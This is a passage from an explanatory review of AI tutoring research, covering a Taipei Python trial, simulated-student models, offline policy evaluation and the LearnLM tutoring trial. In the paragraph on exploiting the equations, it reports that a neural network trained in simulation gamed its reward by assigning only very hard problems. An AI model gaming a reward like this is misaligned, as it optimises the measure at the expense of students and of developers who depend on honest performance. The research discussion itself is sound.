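Experienced players rated StudentSim's chess tutor, and Suh and colleagues' 283 participants chose between replies they had just read, but neither study tested anyone later. Some studies of other teaching policies did test real students later. In a 2026 trial in Taipei, a policy that chose each student's next exercise, but didn't write any of the tutor's messages, produced a modest gain.

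### Five months of Python in Taipei

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested their policy in a Python course at ten Taipei high schools. They randomly assigned 1,047 students to two groups. Both groups watched the same lectures, had to solve about 15 practice problems in each module, and could ask the same chatbot for help. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed not to give direct answers. One group got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem from four levels.

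Students then took a written exam at school with no digital devices allowed, so it measured what they could do without the chatbot. The exam came within two weeks of the last homework deadline and 11 or 12 weeks after the first. It included topics from months earlier, but the results don't separate early topics from late ones.

The table gives the adaptive group's advantage in standard deviations, with intervals calculated from the reported standard errors. The adjusted rows control for differences in school, grade and background.

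| Sample | Students | Advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 770 | 0.16 | 0.01 to 0.30 |
| Main sample, adjusted | 716 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| With final-year students, adjusted | 839 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.23 |

The adaptive group averaged 35.5 points and the other group 31.8. An advantage of 0.15 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. Chung and colleagues equate it with six to nine months of schooling, assuming that a school year raises scores by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. That range comes from other kinds of tests, and the comparison is hard to take literally for a course that lasted five months.

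The main sample leaves out 94 students who didn't take the exam, 29 flagged for cheating and 154 in their final year. The researchers had preregistered the first two exclusions. They added the third because the final-year students had a shortened course and the algorithm worked for only about half of it. That is a reasonable ground, but the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance when those students are included. The two groups lost almost the same share of students, 26.7% and 26.2%, so uneven dropout probably doesn't explain the difference.

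### A simulated student made of equations

The algorithm did use simulated students, but no language model played them. Each one was a short set of equations that predicted how many serious attempts a student would need to solve a problem. After each problem, the expected number for a standard problem changes as follows:

new effort = c + (old effort − c) × e^(−τ(1.2 + a))

Here c is the lowest effort the student can reach, τ is the student's learning speed, and a is the problem's difficulty, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. Suppose a student needs four attempts at first, could eventually need only one, and has a learning speed of 0.2. An easy problem lowers the expected effort to 3.4 attempts, and a very hard one to 2.3. The equation assumes that harder problems always teach more.

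Chung and colleagues fitted these equations to students in an earlier pilot course, which gave them a collection of possible learners. For each new student, the algorithm tracked the probability that the student matched each learner in the collection and updated it by Bayes' rule after each problem. Suppose a fast learner would average two attempts on a problem and a slow one four, and both are equally likely beforehand. If the student needs two attempts, the probability that the student is the fast learner rises to 65%. From the fourth module on, the researchers replaced the pilot data with data from earlier modules of the current course.

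To choose the next problem, the algorithm tried each of the four difficulty levels in 50 simulated continuations of ten problems. It then picked the level with the highest average reward. These were rollouts like CollabLLM's, but without conversation. The simulated student never read a hint, so the rollouts couldn't show which wording helps.

The reward was 1 when the difficulty matched a pacing rule that the researchers had written by hand, and 0.25 lower for each level of mismatch. The rule called for harder problems as the student approached their lowest possible effort. The reward didn't include a test score either, so the trial tested a teaching rule based on expert judgment, together with a fitted model for applying it to each student.

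The language models were instead used to analyze real students' work. One compared successive versions of the students' code and counted only attempts that changed the logic, ignoring corrections to typos and spacing. This count explained 14% of the variation in learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw number of attempts. Other features, such as whether students asked for explanations or just for the answer, came from their chats with the tutor. A language model may be useful for interpreting what real students do even if it would be poor at simulating them.

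The equations could also be exploited. In simulation, Chung and colleagues trained a neural network on the same reward as an alternative to planning, and it learned to set only very hard problems. Judging by the formula, it probably did so because this strategy loses reward only at the start and a simulated student never gives up. After two very hard problems, the student in the example is close enough to the minimum effort that the pacing rule calls for very hard problems from then on. The researchers added a penalty for starting with problems that were too hard, and used the planning algorithm, not this network, in the trial.

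### Personal choice or harder problems

The adaptive group got harder problems on average, so its gain may have come from matching difficulty to the student or simply from more difficult practice. In the simulations, the planning algorithm's problems averaged 2.7 on the difficulty scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.8 for the fixed order.

Chung and colleagues argue against the second explanation using the pilot, in which some students had received problems of random difficulty. Among 28 students, practice one level harder was associated with an exam score 0.42 standard deviations higher, with a standard error of 0.36. This estimate is too uncertain to rule out an effect of difficulty, and it is larger than the whole gain in the trial. A better check would be to add a third group in which each student received the sequence the algorithm had chosen for someone else, so that the problems would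 be just as hard but their order wouldn't be tailored to the student.

The benefit appeared mainly among beginners, who gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students with some Python experience gained 0.01. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.066).

Students in both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group made more attempts and spent more time. In a statistical analysis, this extra effort accounted for nearly all of the gain. Effort wasn't randomly assigned, so the analysis can't establish that effort caused the gain. The result is still a reason to be careful with length penalties in tutoring, since a penalty like CollabLLM's would have counted the extra work against the policy.

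In a small test of wording within the same trial, Chung and colleagues randomly gave the chatbot one of three teaching styles: guiding students to discover the idea, drilling them with quick feedback, or acting as a study partner. Exam scores didn't differ significantly between the styles, but the margins of error were about 0.16 standard deviations, so the test could have missed a difference as large as the gain from choosing exercises.

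### Policies that did better with the model than with students

In simulation, the Taipei algorithm earned 94% of the maximum reward and a fixed order earned 58%. But the simulated students followed the same equations the algorithm used for planning, so the comparison assumed the equations were right. Chung and colleagues therefore treat the trial with real students as the main test.

In *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017) warned that simulations can overestimate how well a new teaching policy will work. They proposed testing every policy on several student models, including some not used to design it, and putting the results in a table with policies as rows and models as columns. The predicted final test scores below are invented.

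| Policy | Student model A | Student model B | Student model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order | 60 | 55 | 58 |
| Policy designed with model A | 75 | 50 | 54 |
| Simple rule | 66 | 60 | 59 |

A developer who tested only on model A would choose the second policy, which does worse than the usual order on the other two models. The simple rule beats the usual order on all three models, though its lead on model A is smaller than the second policy's. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* applies the method to software for teaching fractions and to an earlier laboratory task in which people learn a concept from examples. It reports that the method could identify both policies likely to fail and policies likely to help.

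Even agreement among the models doesn't guarantee that a policy will work better with real students. The same researchers later used the method to pick a simple policy for the fractions software. Several models predicted that it would beat the alternative, but an experiment with real students showed no significant difference. The researchers concluded that these students differed from the ones whose data had been used to build the models, and that the problems had come in a different order. None of the models had accounted for either change.

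Chung and colleagues list 31 earlier comparisons of adaptive teaching with an alternative. Adaptive teaching had a clear advantage in 14, there was no significant difference in 12, and results in the other five varied by measure, subject or group of students. The choice of alternative also matters. In experiments up to 2018, learned policies that succeeded had often been compared only with random ordering or another weak policy, while unsuccessful ones had more often been compared with a sensible order designed by people.

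Learned policies have done best with vocabulary and other separate facts, where psychologists have good models of memory. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson used a model in which each German word was unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned, and a temporarily learned word could slip back to unlearned. To maximize the number of permanently learned words, as measured by a delayed test, his policy always selected the word most likely to become permanently learned if practiced next. This objective directly rewards delayed benefit, and it depends on the model's distinction between a word the student can repeat now and one they will still know later. Atkinson's experiment with real learners succeeded, but learned policies have had much less success in ordering topics that build on one another, as a mathematics tutor must.

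### Testing a policy on old records

Another way to test a policy before a trial avoids student models altogether. If an earlier system chose activities partly at random, developers can look for students who happened to receive what the new policy would have chosen. They then give those students' outcomes more weight:

estimated value = average of [ reward × product of (p_new / p_old) ]

For each choice in a student's record, p_new is the probability that the new policy would make that choice, and p_old is the probability that the old system would. Suppose the old system picked one of four activities at random and the new policy always picks a particular one. A student who received that activity counts four times, and the others don't count. The estimate is unbiased, but it quickly gets noisier with more choices because fewer records match the new policy, about one in 1,024 after five choices.

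In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues used recorded play to select policies for ordering the concepts in a game, then tested the best ones with 2,000 students. The adaptive policy raised an achievement score by 32% compared with random and expert-designed orders. The score measured progress in the game, so it is weaker evidence of learning than an exam outside the game.

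This method is hard to use for a conversational tutor. A game may offer a few activities at each step, but a tutor can write practically unlimited different messages, so almost no recorded conversation will match what a new policy would write word for word. Developers could group messages into broad types, such as hints and worked answers, but to compare exact wordings they need a simulator or new data from students.

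### New material as the test

The LearnLM trial on the Eedi platform, which supplied the figures for pupils' second attempts, also measured a later outcome. Each mathematics unit on Eedi builds on the one before, so *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* uses the first question of the next unit to test whether help with one topic carries over to another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

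| Help after a mistake | Same question again | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4 | 56.2 |
| Chat with a human tutor | 91.2 | 60.7 |
| Chat with LearnLM, supervised by a tutor | 93.0 | 66.2 |

Human tutors beat a written hint by 26 points when students retried the same question, but by only 4.5 points on a new question. A reward for correcting the mistake would therefore greatly overstate how much the chat helped with later work. It would also barely distinguish LearnLM from the human tutors, although LearnLM led them by 5.5 points on the new question.

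That lead is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. A developer would need about 600 sessions with each kind of help for a 5.5-point difference to be twice its standard error. The measure also depends on which unit comes next, not on how much time has passed, so it tests transfer but not whether pupils remember the method weeks later.

This trial compared LearnLM with human tutors and written hints. It did not test a policy trained on simulated students. It also didn't compare LearnLM with an otherwise identical model trained differently, so it can't show what any training method contributed. The results partly reflect the work of human tutors, who read every LearnLM message before it was sent and changed about a quarter of them.

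The most common reason for edits was the pace of the conversation (44%). LearnLM often kept asking pupils to explain their thinking after they had found the answer and wanted to move on. Tutors said that some pupils became frustrated and lost interest. A tutoring model trained with a simulated student who patiently answers every question has no incentive to learn when to stop. In this trial, people made that decision.

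### How rarely anyone measures later learning

Experiments with chatbots in education tend to be short. Chung and colleagues describe a review of ChatGPT's effects in which 31 of the 44 studies of learning performance lasted eight weeks or less. A study can also measure learning without testing whether it lasts or carries over to new material. Adak and colleagues classify the Taipei trial as showing learning gains in people, but they do not place it in their stricter category for transfer or delayed retention.

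Only one of their 88 studies was in the stricter category, an experiment with mathematics practice by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026). According to Adak and colleagues, it shows that immediate success and durable learning need not go together. The hint example has the same pattern.

Fifteen of the 88 studies trained a tutor or otherwise optimized its teaching policy. Of these, only the Taipei trial measured learning in people, and its policy controlled the difficulty of exercises. Fourteen studies used simulated students to train a tutor, to test one or to study the simulation itself. None of the fourteen measured human learning, even with a test straight after the lesson.

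The collection therefore contains no trial of a conversational tutor trained on simulated students and judged by a delayed test of real students. It covers work up to the end of August 2026 and isn't complete, so such a trial may exist elsewhere.
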